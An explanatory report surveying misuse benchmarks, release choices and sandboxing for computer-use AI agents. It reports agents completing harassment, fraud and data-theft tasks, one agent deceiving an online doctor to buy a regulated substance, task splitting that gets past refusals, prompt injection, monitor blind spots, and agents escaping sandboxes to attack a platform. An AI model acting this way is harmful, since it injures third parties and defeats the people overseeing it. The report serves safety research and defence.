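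Refusals trained into a model's weights are harder to remove than a confirmation request, but further training can weaken them. In Anthropic's campaign test, the fully trained models refused, while a version with less refusal training scored near the maximum. Anthropic has not released that version to the public, although it lets some outside evaluators test models without refusal training. If a model's weights are open, anyone with enough skill and computing power can try to make a similar version.

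### Arguments for each approach

Privacy may be the best reason to want an open GUI agent. The agent sees whatever is on the screen, which on a phone can include private messages, medical results and bank balances. A hosted model has to receive those screenshots. The monitoring that makes hosted release safer also means that the company's software, and sometimes its staff, may examine what customers do. An agent that runs entirely on the user's own computer doesn't have to send screenshots to anyone. This advantage follows from how the agents work, but it requires a computer that can run the model. People can also connect Open-AutoGLM to a hosted model, which then receives their screenshots.

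Open release also gives access to people companies leave out. Operator's first users had to live in the United States and pay for a subscription, while anyone with suitable hardware could download UI-TARS. Developers can also adapt open agents, without asking permission, to languages, disabilities or old office systems that large companies have overlooked. It is unclear how many people benefit, because download counts don't show what people did with the agent.

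Supporters of open release also argue that it makes outside scrutiny easier. Outsiders can study an open agent for as long as they like without asking its developer, and in 2026 researchers found flaws in open phone agents this way. Outsiders also test hosted models, as Gray Swan did, but on the company's terms. Anthropic now requires external evaluators to leave its blocking classifiers on, so their results reflect what customers encounter but give less information about how the model would behave if somebody got past the classifiers.

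Staged release makes sense when nobody knows how people will misuse a new ability, because a developer can publish a hosted model's weights later but can't withdraw weights it has already published. Starting with a small group of users also gives the developer time to find problems. Internal and outside testing led OpenAI to add safeguards to Operator before the public could use it. That supports careful testing before release more than it supports staged release, since a developer could do the same testing before publishing an open model.

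There is much less evidence that monitoring accounts has prevented fraud or bulk abuse through GUI agents. The launch documents could describe only what the companies planned to do, and refusal rates measure only how a model responds in a test. To show that monitoring works, a company would have to publish how many abusive accounts it had closed, what those accounts were doing and how long it took to detect them. Harm done with open agents would be even harder to measure, because no company monitors them.

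Criminals can misuse a model even when its developer hosts it. The PromptSpy malware, for example, relied on Google's hosted Gemini. But Google could refuse the malware's requests once it knew where they came from, whereas a developer cannot block requests to an open model that a malware operator runs on a private server.

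## Tests of harmful requests, 2025 to 2026

The refusal rates that developers published came from tests they designed and scored themselves. In 2025 and 2026, outside researchers built public tests in which they gave the same harmful requests to agents from several companies. Most of these tests also record whether the agent completed the task, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

### How a misuse test works

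A misuse test needs a computer that the agent can damage without consequences. Researchers usually run a real operating system, most often Ubuntu Linux, inside a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and restore it to a saved state before each task. Several tests reuse software from the OSWorld benchmark. For each task, the researchers write an instruction, set up the necessary files and programs, and let the agent take a limited number of steps, often 15.

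Researchers who test agents with harmful requests have to decide whether harm occurred. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark CUAHarm, which uses rules to check the machine after the run, for example to see whether a security setting has changed. Such rules give consistent results and don't rely on what the agent claims to have done. They work less well for harassing messages or forged documents, which can take many forms.

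Other researchers use a language model to judge the record of each run. Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Harm*, compared their judge with human annotators. The judge scored 0.76 on whether the agent had completed the task and 0.79 on whether it had acted safely, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, gave the judge for their benchmark OS-Blind a written list of the outcomes that count as harmful in each task. The judge's agreement with human experts, corrected for chance, was 0.945 for one agent and 0.864 for another.

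### Refusing, attempting and completing

An agent that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still fail to carry it out. Suppose researchers ask two agents to post fake reviews and give each of them 20 requests:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 10 | 2 |
| Attempted but failed | 2 | 10 |
| Completed | 8 | 8 |
| Completed, as a share of all requests | 40% | 40% |
| Completed, as a share of attempts | 80% | 44% |

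Both agents completed the same number of harmful requests. Dividing completions by attempts makes Agent A look almost twice as dangerous, although it refused half the requests and Agent B refused only a tenth. Agent B's failures were mostly due to errors in operating the screen. If it operated the screen as well as Agent A, it would complete about 14 of the 20 requests.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), which tested scientific agents rather than GUI agents, reports that the model GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of harmful requests sent to it directly and that 2.7% of the requests succeeded. About half were neither explicitly refused nor successful.

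*RiOSWorld*, by Yang, Shao and colleagues, measured risky intention and completion separately for ten models. Of the benchmark's 492 tasks, 254 involve danger from the environment, such as a phishing site, and 238 involve danger from the user's request. A language model judged intention from each agent's reasoning and actions, while fixed rules checked completion. When the danger came from the user, agents showed a risky intention in 81.33% of runs and completed the goal in 59.07%. The gap was widest for unethical social media posts, with rates of 87.7% for intention and 21.5% for completion, and much narrower for harmful operations on the system itself, with rates of 91.3% and 84.0%.

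Some of those 238 tasks involve a careless user rather than a malicious one, such as someone who exposes private data by mistake. Yang and colleagues tested their tasks repeatedly, favoured those that often led to harm, and made some easier to complete because agents were still weak. The 59.07% is therefore not an estimate for harmful requests in general. They also report that 64.59% of agents with a risky intention failed to complete the goal, but this is inconsistent with their overall totals of 84.93% for intention and 59.64% for completion. With those totals, the failure rate could be at most about 48%.

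Repeating a test changes the rate too. Ding and colleagues ran each of their 300 tasks three times and counted a task as harmful if any run did harm. Claude 4.5 Opus did harm on 48.0% of the tasks by that rule. It did harm in all three runs on only 89 tasks (29.7%), so its average single-run rate was between 36% and 42%. The 48.0% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying, while the single-run rate better describes the outcome of a single request.

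### Requests that sound harmful and requests that don't

OS-Harm has 150 tasks covering deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection, and misbehaviour by the model. The tasks involve violations including harassment, copyright infringement, disinformation and data theft, in programs such as an email client and a browser. Kuntz and colleagues tested o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models, and found that all tended to comply directly with many of the misuse requests.

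Newer models did better on this benchmark. When Ding and colleagues ran it in 2026, Claude 4.5 Sonnet behaved unsafely on 9.0% of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus on 9.3%. ByteDance's open model UI-TARS-1.5 did so on 40.7%, even with an added instruction to look out for harm. These rates combine all three kinds of harm, so they don't measure how often each model obeyed a malicious user.

Every instruction in OS-Blind, published in April 2026, looks harmless. In 159 of the 300 tasks, the danger is already in the environment, such as in a scam email. In the other 141, the agent causes the harm itself while carrying out an ordinary-looking request, in categories such as data theft, malware, fraud and harassment. The same two Claude models did harm on 73.0% and 48.0% of the tasks. Most of the other agents did harm on more than 90%, and the open models that worked alone never refused a task.

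In many of these tasks, someone else has deceived an honest user, which is not strictly misuse. When Ding and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state a malicious purpose, the harm rate fell substantially. The agents' refusals therefore depended heavily on the wording of the request, and a user who intends harm has no reason to state that purpose.

Dividing the work among several models led to more harm. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 73.0% to 92.7% when one model planned the job and another operated the screen. The researchers also tested Sonnet on 43 tasks it had consistently refused on its own. When they gave it the planner's list of subtasks instead of the original request, it did harm on 79.1% of these tasks, compared with 27.9% when they retested it with the original wording. The planner was better placed to detect a problem, especially when it had to describe a large part of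 the job at once. In a test of 80 tasks, it refused 15 when it handed over each job whole and 5 when it handed over small pieces.

Some defences worked better than others. On 50 tasks where Claude 4.5 Opus had always done harm, an added safety instruction cut its rate of harm from 100% to 50%, but lowered Sonnet's only from 98% to 84%. MirrorGuard, a separate system that watches an agent and corrects its reasoning, cut the rate for the open model EvoCUA-8B from 100% to 24%, but it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks, which would make the agent hard to use.

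### Chat, terminal and graphical interface

CUAHarm tests how a model's behaviour changes with the way it accesses the computer. The paper describes its 104 tasks as expert-written, although language models drafted some of them, which people then revised and rated. Of the 104 tasks, 52 require control of a computer, in categories such as credential theft, data tampering, system disruption and hiding traces. The other 52 are requests that a chatbot could also answer, such as writing fake news.

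Tian and colleagues use only the 52 computer-use tasks for their main comparison, because the other 52 don't require operating a computer. Through a terminal, where the agent types commands instead of clicking, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90.4% of the computer-use tasks but only 17.3% of the others. Its rate over all 104 tasks would be 54%.

These are the results for the computer-use tasks:

| Model | Completed, graphical | Completed, terminal | Refused, graphical | Refused, terminal |
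|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.2% | 42.3% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 57.7% | 11.5% | 28.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% | 53.8% | 42.3% | 44.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.8% | 59.6% | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.3% | 51.9% | 61.5% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 84.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 13.5% | 80.8% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
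| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.3% | 65.4% | 23.1% | 9.6% |
| Average | 28.0% | 65.2% | 24.8% | 23.3% |

All nine models completed more harmful tasks through the terminal than through the graphical interface. Tian and colleagues' figures show nearly the same average refusal rate for both, with four models refusing more through the graphical interface and five refusing less, although they write that the models refused less through the terminal. The interfaces differed mainly in what the models managed to do after agreeing. Of the tasks they didn't refuse, the models completed 85% through the terminal and 37% through the graphical interface, where they opened irrelevant programs, got stuck in them or had trouble clicking the right button.

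GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet completed none of the tasks through the graphical interface, although they refused fewer than half of them. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 53.8%, so Claude 4 Sonnet's score of zero may reflect a poor fit with the test software. Because each model tried each task only once, a single task shifts a rate by almost two percentage points.

Refusals prevented some harm. Working through the terminal, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 59.6% of the harmful tasks and 82.7% of harmless tasks with the same structure and difficulty. It refused none of the harmless tasks.

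The comparison with chat uses the other 52 requests:

| Model | Completed, chat | Completed, terminal | Refused, chat | Refused, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 92.3% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5.8% | 30.8% | 94.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3.8% | 21.2% | 96.2% | 78.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.7% | 23.1% | 92.3% | 76.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0% | 1.9% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
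| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.8% | 17.3% | 71.2% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.4% | 34.6% | 84.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 42.3% | 67.3% | 57.7% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.6% | 44.2% | 86.5% | 55.8% |
| Average | 13.5% | 28.0% | 86.1% | 72.0% |

Eight of the nine models, all except Gemini 2.5 Pro, were less cautious as agents than in chat. The set-up may explain part of the difference. The paper lists public sites such as ChatGPT as its chat interfaces, and these may have had their own safeguards. The agents also had standing instructions that discouraged giving up.

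Tian and colleagues tested UI-TARS-1.5 to see the effect of scaffolding, which is extra software that helps a model plan, remember and use tools. UI-TARS completed 42.3% of the computer-use tasks through the graphical interface and refused 3.9%. Of the chat-style requests, it completed 30.8% and refused the same share. They conclude that scaffolding amplifies the risk, because 42.3% is well above the graphical average of 28.0%. But UI-TARS is a different model from the other nine, and two of those completed more without scaffolding. Isolating the effect of scaffolding would require running the same model with and without it.

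The researchers also tested language models as monitors for agent misuse. The monitors detected an average of 77% of the malicious computer-use tasks when they could read the agent's reasoning, compared with about 94% of the chat-style requests. A single step, such as copying a file, can look harmless, so a monitor may need information about the agent's goal. These figures cover only malicious tasks, so they don't show how often the monitors would have flagged harmless ones.

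### What the graphical interface adds

CUAHarm's computer-use tasks mostly involve files, accounts, networks and system settings, the kinds of work a terminal is best at. UI-TARS handled one of them by opening a terminal window on the desktop and typing a command. Later comparisons on harmless tasks no longer show a general advantage for the terminal. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave graphical and command-line agents the same 440 desktop tasks. The best graphical agent completed 59.1% and the best command-line agent 48.2%, which rose to 69.3% after the researchers added to its ready-made commands.

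*OpenComputer* (2026) reports similar results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 343 tasks suited to both methods. The model completed 73.0% through the graphical interface, averaging 622 seconds per task, and 67.2% through the terminal, averaging 141 seconds. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that every command-line agent beat every graphical one on 45 phone tasks chosen to favour the command line. The terminal is usually faster where it works, so the graphical interface is mainly useful for the many messaging, shopping and social media apps that offer no command line and no open API.

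In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested misuse in such apps. They point out that the web version of Douyin, a Chinese video app, has no direct messages or livestream interaction, so an agent needs the phone app to reach people that way. Taps in a phone app also lack the technical traces that websites usually use to recognise an automated browser.

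The researchers used real phones and 27 commercial apps. A person approved every action and blocked the final one, such as sending a message, if it would do harm. A blocked run still counted as completed. The researchers defined misuse as a request whose outcome would break one of six laws and regulations. They based 144 tasks on officially disclosed violations. Harassment was the largest category, at 38.1%, followed by false information, unfair competition (such as fake reviews), content that inflames social divisions, fraud, and illegal or regulated goods.

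Five agents attempted 50 of these tasks on a phone. The table also shows how often each refused at the first step in a larger set of 1,381 requests, when it had seen only the phone's home screen:

| Model | Refused at first step | Refused during the phone run | Completed on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 76% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 14% | 86% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 7.5% | 20% | 78% |
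| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 0% | 78% |

The three commercial models refused more often once they had started carrying out tasks, though differences between the sets of tasks may explain some of the increase. But when Claude models refused on OS-Blind, they almost always did so at the first step, possibly because OS-Blind's first screenshot can already show something suspicious, while a home screen shows only icons.

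The open models AutoGLM-Phone and GUI-Owl refused none of the misuse requests, although GUI-Owl classified 68.8% of them as harmful when the researchers asked it only to judge them. GUI-Owl ran on a single consumer graphics card and took 58 seconds per task on average, compared with 78 seconds for a person and between 204 and 320 seconds for the commercial models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Seed 2.0 Pro rarely refused either harassment or fraud, but both refused harassment more often. Fraud was also among the easiest kinds of misuse for agents to complete, because on screen it often consists of sending an ordinary message. Outside the five-agent comparison, Sun and colleagues report that an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 deceived an online doctor to obtain a prescription for a regulated substance and then bought it.

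Some of the failures to refuse that the study counts are debatable. One category, 11.6% of the tasks, includes flaunting wealth and promoting views against marriage or childbearing, which many people would not call misuse. The study also had no terminal or chat version of the phone tasks, so it shows how far a graphical agent can get in real apps, but not whether the graphical interface itself makes a model more willing to do harm.

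### From test results to real harm

Sandbox tests leave out most of the obstacles a criminal would face. Ding and colleagues used copies of phishing sites because real ones soon disappear, and an imitation of Gmail because the real service requires authentication. Tian and colleagues gave every agent the administrator password, which a computer's owner has but a thief may not. Outside a test, banks can stop payments, platforms can close accounts, and recipients may not believe fraudulent messages.

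The phone study came closer to real conditions, but it blocked the final action, so it did not test whether the app would have rejected it. For tasks such as mass reporting or commenting, Sun and colleagues counted two actions as success. An agent that can report two posts has the skill to report a thousand, but a platform is much more likely to notice a thousand reports.

Errors in scoring can make agents look less capable than they are. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five ordinary benchmarks had recorded as failures, and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. For OSWorld, on which OS-Harm, RiOSWorld and OS-Blind build, 10 of 57 verdicts (17.5%) were wrong. In eight of these runs the agent had succeeded in a way that the checker didn't detect, and in the other two the task was broken. In a misuse test, undetected successes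 would leave real harm uncounted. However, misuse benchmarks have their own checks, so the 17.5% doesn't apply directly to them. Dong and colleagues also didn't audit recorded successes, where errors would make agents look more capable than they are.

The age of the models matters more. OS-Harm, RiOSWorld and CUAHarm tested models from 2025 or earlier, many of which failed at harmful tasks because they could barely use a mouse. In CUAHarm, models failed at 63% of the tasks they had agreed to attempt through the graphical interface. By September 2026, GUI agents had surpassed people on many standard benchmarks, according to *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), so current agents cannot be relied on to fail as often. The old refusal rates are also an unreliable guide, because developers have since retrained their models, and refusals on OS-Harm-style requests appear to have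 improved.

### Models from the second half of 2026

The main figures on deliberate misuse of the newest models through a graphical interface are still the developers' own, such as Anthropic's for Mythos 5.1. The most recent outside test, *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, November 2026), gives agents instructions with no harmful intent. It contains 600 office tasks in which no single screen shows anything wrong. The agent can recognise the harm only by combining two facts, for example that a client is pregnant and that the spa session it is about to book for her is too hot. Each task also has a harmless version with one fact changed. Scoring uses the server's log of what the agent confirmed, so it needs no judge.

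Claude Opus 5.5 never carried out the harmful booking or its equivalent. Claude Opus 5 did so in at most 0.7% of runs and GPT-6.1-sol in at most 3.6%. Other general-purpose models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, did so in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs.

Results on the harmless twins of these tasks show how much of this safety came from judgement rather than from failing to finish. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 78.4% of the harmless tasks and stopped without finishing on most of the rest. GPT-6.1-sol completed 83.6% at its low reasoning setting, where its harm rate was 3.6%. At its high setting, it did harm in 0.2% of runs but completed only 24.2% of the harmless tasks, mostly because it ran out of steps. Its harm rate alone would therefore overstate its caution.

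The more harmful models could usually identify harmful tasks. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, their harm rates fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. Zhou and colleagues also showed several models the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed. With reasoning turned on, the models' answer was to stop on 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks, yet they carried out between 18% and 51% of those tasks when working as agents. GUI-Owl had shown the same gap in phone tests, identifying most of the misuse but refusing none of it.

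## Sandboxes and limits on what an agent may do, 2025 to 2026

A model may carry out a task even when it can identify the task as harmful, so developers also set limits that apply regardless of the model's output. Microsoft announced such limits for Windows 11 in *Microsoft Execution Containers* in October 2026, writing that "an agent cannot be its own security authority". The developer or an organisation decides what the agent may access, and software that the agent cannot change enforces that decision.

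### A remote browser or virtual machine

An agent that runs on a separate computer cannot open the files on its user's laptop, watch the screen or click in the user's other windows. OpenAI's Operator, for example, ran in a remote browser. A virtual machine gives the agent a whole separate desktop, so it can use office programs as well as websites.

Microsoft rents out virtual machines for agents to run on, under the name Windows 365 for Agents. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes them as fully separate from the user's machine. If an attacker takes over the agent, any damage to the computer is confined to a cloud machine that the customer can discard.

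The service was generally available by June 2026. In November, Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a preview that lets these agents use applications on a company's own network, and a private preview of persistent machines rather than disposable ones. Both are useful to businesses, since much of their work goes through old internal programs and some of it runs for a long time. But both weaken the separation, because an agent that can open the accounting system can damage it from the cloud as easily as from an office computer, and malware that gets onto a persistent machine may still be there for the next job.

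### A separate account on the user's computer

In October 2025, Microsoft announced the agent workspace for work that involves files on the user's own PC, which is inconvenient to do on a remote machine. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the agent gets its own standard account, without administrator rights, and works in its own Windows session and desktop while the user carries on in another. A side effect listed among the known issues in Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) was that users who tried to shut down the PC could see a warning that someone else was still using it.

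Separate sessions keep the agent away from the user's desktop, clipboard, keyboard and mouse. They also let Windows attribute each action to the agent's account, so an administrator can distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Websites don't get this information, so if the agent logs in to an online shop as the user, its actions appear there as the user's.

Files are less well separated. The agent has only limited access to the user's profile (the directory that holds their files and settings), but it can get access to six folders there: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. At first, turning on the feature let any agent in the workspace read and change all six. Test versions of Windows have asked for consent since December 2025, and the user can choose for each agent whether to always allow access, decide at each request, or never allow it. The choice covers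 all six folders together, so an agent allowed in to fetch a receipt from Downloads can also get a tax return from Documents. By default, the agent can also use any program installed for all users of the computer.

Browsers normally keep saved logins in the profile but outside those six folders, so a browser that the agent opens in its own account should start without the user's logins. This protection lasts until the user logs in there so that the agent can do its job.

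The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. Microsoft released it as a preview to volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows, and warned them that malicious text in a document or on the screen could lead an agent to leak data or install malware.

By late 2026 Microsoft had a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which could apply different kinds of isolation through one set of rules. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that it became generally available on Windows 11 in October. OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenClaw and other agents supported it, and Microsoft expected Anthropic's Claude Code and others to add support.

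The more mature part of MXC is the process container, which runs a program inside the user's own session but restricts the files and network addresses it can reach. This suits coding agents, which run a lot of unreviewed code. It is less effective for a GUI agent, because restricting the agent's access to files does little if it can click in another program that has no such restrictions. A GUI agent needs a separate session, and in June Microsoft still listed isolated sessions as experimental on the project's page. The first release was to support only non-interactive sessions, which suit background jobs better than desktop control. The management tools that Microsoft promised in October were also for process containers.

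### A separate display on a phone

Android can run an app on a virtual display, which exists in the phone's memory and does not have to appear on its screen. In February 2026 Google announced that its Gemini assistant would use a virtual window to operate a limited set of apps on some Samsung and Pixel phones. The user can keep using the phone while the agent works, and the agent's taps do not land on the app the user has open.

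A separate display isolates an agent much less than a separate account does. The agent uses the user's own copy of the shopping app, with the same login, saved address and payment card. It stays out of the banking app only because of a scope restriction, the list of permitted apps.

### An agent that files an expense claim

Suppose an employee asks an agent to claim back €48 for a train ticket and €130 for a hotel. The employer could define the agent's scope like this:

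| | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read the folder with this trip's receipts | Change the receipts or open other documents |
| Apps and sites | Use the company's expenses site | Use email, the bank's site or any other site |
| Actions | Start a draft claim, fill it in and attach receipts | Change the account that receives the money, or approve claims |
| Credentials | Use a login that expires after 30 minutes and works only for this employee's draft claims | See or store the employee's password |
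| Submission | Present the finished claim for €178 | Submit it before the employee approves |

An operating system can enforce limits on which files and sites an agent may use. *Microsoft Execution Containers* gives the example of a coding agent that may change a website's files but may only read the server's settings. If the agent tried to change the settings to finish faster, Windows would block it.

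Windows cannot enforce the limit on actions in the same way. The pages for drafting a claim and changing a bank account are on the same site, so a rule about network addresses permits both or neither. Either the expenses service must refuse the change, or another program must work out what each click would do.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a mistake or theft can do harm. If someone steals the login ten minutes into the job, it works for another twenty, and only on draft claims. Microsoft says an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". Access to all six user folders falls well short of that, and access to a single shared folder for receipts would be closer.

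Approval makes most sense for steps that are hard to undo. The employee can correct a draft claim at any time, so nobody needs to approve each field, but the employer may pay a submitted claim before anyone notices an error. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that frequent approval requests tire users, who then approve actions without checking them.

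If one of the receipts contained hidden text telling the agent to redirect the payment, the model might follow it, but under these limits it would not have permission to change the account. The limits would not stop an employee from claiming for a forged hotel bill, because the agent would read the permitted folder, use the permitted site and submit the €178 claim with its user's approval.

### Rules that depend on the purpose

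CSAgent, a system built by Gong and colleagues, checks individual actions. It is based on the observation that the same action can be safe for one purpose and dangerous for another. For example, deleting a file is reasonable if the user named that file. If the user only asked for a general clean-up, the file should at least be old and in a temporary folder.

Each app comes with a set of rules, organised by function and then by the user's likely intention. A function is something the app can do, such as sending an email. Some functions are always allowed, such as reading the time, and some always need special handling, such as the user's confirmation before a system reset. The rest are allowed under conditions. When the agent is about to use function $F$ for intention $i$, CSAgent looks up the rules $P(i)$ and allows the action only if

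$$\forall\, r \in P(i):\ \text{validate}(r, CV) = \text{true}$$

This means every rule $r$ must hold in the current situation, $CV$, a list of facts taken from the user's request, the device and the agent's own actions. In the expense example, one rule might require the total on the form to equal the total the user gave. If the agent had typed €718 instead of €178, the rule would fail, and CSAgent would either ask the user what to do or explain the problem to the agent so it could try again.

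On Android, CSAgent has to work out which function a tap triggers, because the tap itself gives only coordinates. It finds the element at those coordinates in the accessibility tree and looks up the function that belongs to it. For example, it identifies a tap at (940, 1560) as "send message" and applies the rules for sending messages. The method depends on the tree, so it probably works less well for apps whose trees are incomplete.

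Developers can write the rules themselves or have a language model draft them from an app's documentation. Most graphical apps have no suitable documentation, so the model reads their source code to learn what each button does. Gong and colleagues generate the rules before the agent runs, because models are inconsistent at writing them. When a model wrote rules for the same functions several times, with randomness set to zero, the results had an average similarity of only 0.76, where 1 is identical. Fixing the rules in advance lets developers review them and gives every user the same ones. A language model still has to work out the user's intention from the request, which it does while the agent plans its first steps.

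Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent on three benchmarks, one each for agents that use commands, APIs and graphical interfaces. It blocked more than 99.36% of attacks, but it added 6.83% to the time tasks took, or about 20 seconds on a five-minute job, and reduced the agents' usefulness by 9.33%. Most people would notice the lost usefulness more than the delay. These figures cover all three kinds of agent, so they don't measure how well CSAgent protects graphical ones.

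CSAgent assumes that the user is honest and the agent program is trustworthy. It is designed to stop a model that has misunderstood something or been misled by a stranger's text. A user who wants to send a threatening message meets the rules for sending messages by stating the recipient and the content. The rules can also be incomplete. The researchers compare writing a perfect set to writing software without bugs, and propose collecting reports of wrong decisions so that developers can keep correcting the rules.

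### Checking what a click would hit

*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of checker, designed to address the problem that agents often click on the wrong thing. The checker runs outside the agent. For each click, it compares the surrounding part of the screenshot with example images of permitted and forbidden buttons, and the agent's written reasoning with examples of acceptable and unacceptable intentions. It blocks the click if either comparison indicates danger.

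The researchers tested this on 260 screenshots from 26 professional applications, with one correct click and three wrong ones for each. The best version caught 87.4% of the wrong clicks, missing about 98 of 780, and let through 88.8% of the correct ones, blocking about 29 of 260. Each check took about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, a small fraction of the time a model takes to choose an action.

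Plain buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm" can look the same whether or not clicking them is harmful. In 20 scenarios with such buttons, comparing images caught none of the dangerous clicks, while comparing the agent's reasoning caught all of them. That success depends on the agent giving its real reason. The dangerous examples included reasoning that openly mentioned sending stolen keys, but an attacker who controls the agent could make it write something more innocent. Liu and colleagues did not test attempts to deceive the checker.

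The checker also cannot detect harm in typed text, such as the body of an email. Because it judges each click separately, it misses harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps. It needs examples from the kind of work the agent does. With examples from an unrelated dataset, it flagged every harmless instruction.

The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because CSAgent was tested against attacks on agents, while most of the errors in the screenshot test were ordinary misclicks. Setting up CSAgent requires rules for every app and, for graphical apps, usually the source code. The click checker needs only examples, but it can't check whether an email has the right recipient when the agent clicks "Send".

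### Functions instead of clicks

Both systems have to work out what a click means. An app can avoid the problem by offering agents named functions. AppFunctions, introduced with Android 16, lets developers declare functions, such as creating a note, that an authorised assistant can call without opening the app's screen. Windows has agent connectors, which use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving agents tools. Windows keeps a registry of connectors on the computer, runs them inside the agent workspace by default and asks the user before letting an agent use them.

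For the expense claim, the company could offer one function that creates a draft and another that submits it. The agent would supply the amount, the date and the receipt. The system could allow the first function and require approval for the second. A log would record "submit claim, €178" instead of a click at certain coordinates. The company would offer no function for changing the bank account, so the agent could not request that change.

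This protection disappears if the agent can also use the expenses site by clicking through it. An employer that relies on functions has to block the graphical interface or apply the same limits to it. That is awkward, because agents use graphical interfaces largely to reach programs that have no other interface. Developers also have to build and maintain each function, and some may not want agents in their apps at all.

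Named functions also do little against deliberate misuse. An agent can send a threat by calling a messaging function just as it can by clicking "Send". The app's owner does get a clearer record, because repeated calls to one function are easier to count than repeated taps that may have come from a person.

### What isolation leaves exposed

A sandbox protects the computer the agent runs on, but not a bank or mail account that the agent is logged in to. Deleting a disposable virtual machine doesn't recover money the agent has already transferred. The more useful the agent's accounts are, the more of the risk lies in those accounts rather than on the computer. Limits on sites, actions and credentials can protect the accounts, but they work best when the bank or mail provider enforces them. If the bank blocks payments from the agent's login, nobody can use that login to move money, even if it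 is stolen. Running the agent in a sandbox doesn't give an ordinary login that protection.

A sandbox also doesn't stop a criminal from downloading an open agent and running it without restrictions on any computer. MXC, for example, depends on developers to adopt it and declare what their agents need. Companies can require isolation on the machines they manage, and Microsoft plans to let administrators do this through its Intune management service. That would restrict a malicious employee, at least on a work computer. To restrict malware on a victim's phone, the operating system has to apply its rules to every app, as Android's Advanced Protection mode does for accessibility services.

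Sandboxes can also fail to isolate agents. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Microsoft had acknowledged in June that language models were getting better at escaping sandboxes. It planned to add small virtual machines to MXC. These use the computer's hardware to separate an agent from the rest of the system, and should be harder to escape than a process container.

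### Repairing the damage

Some harm will get past all of these limits. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, study what an agent should do after causing harm. In one of their examples, an agent posted a spreadsheet with sensitive employee information in a public channel of a workplace chat program instead of the accounting team's private one. To repair the harm, it deleted the message, checked that only the accounting team still had access to the file, shared it in the right channel and told the people concerned. A sandbox would not have prevented this mistake, because the agent was supposed to use the chat program.

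An agent can often repair damage in several ways, each with different drawbacks. After a malicious software update, it could disconnect the computer from the network, restore a backup or wipe the disk and reinstall everything. To find out what people prefer, Li and colleagues collected judgements on 1,130 pairs of recovery plans. People tended to favour quick, narrowly targeted repairs over thorough ones, even if that meant somewhat less long-term safety. In situations involving mental health support, they gave more weight to consulting the user. Agreement between two people judging the same pair was low, at 0.15 after correcting for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. An agent that repairs damage in the way most people prefer will therefore often do something its own user dislikes.

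BackBench is a benchmark of 50 recovery tasks on Ubuntu desktops, in which an agent starts after the harm has happened and has to put things right. The tasks cover lost access to systems, financial harm, damaged data, deliberate misuse and security breaches. They are based on 25 situations, each used once with a limit of 15 steps and once with a limit of 50.

Li and colleagues compared three versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One worked without help. The other two wrote ten possible plans and chose among them, either with a language model that applied a written list of criteria or with a small model trained on the 1,130 human judgements. People watched pairs of complete attempts and picked the better one. The researchers turned these choices into ratings like those of chess players:

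$$\Pr[i \text{ beats } j] = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}, \qquad R = 1500 + 400 \log_{10} p_i$$

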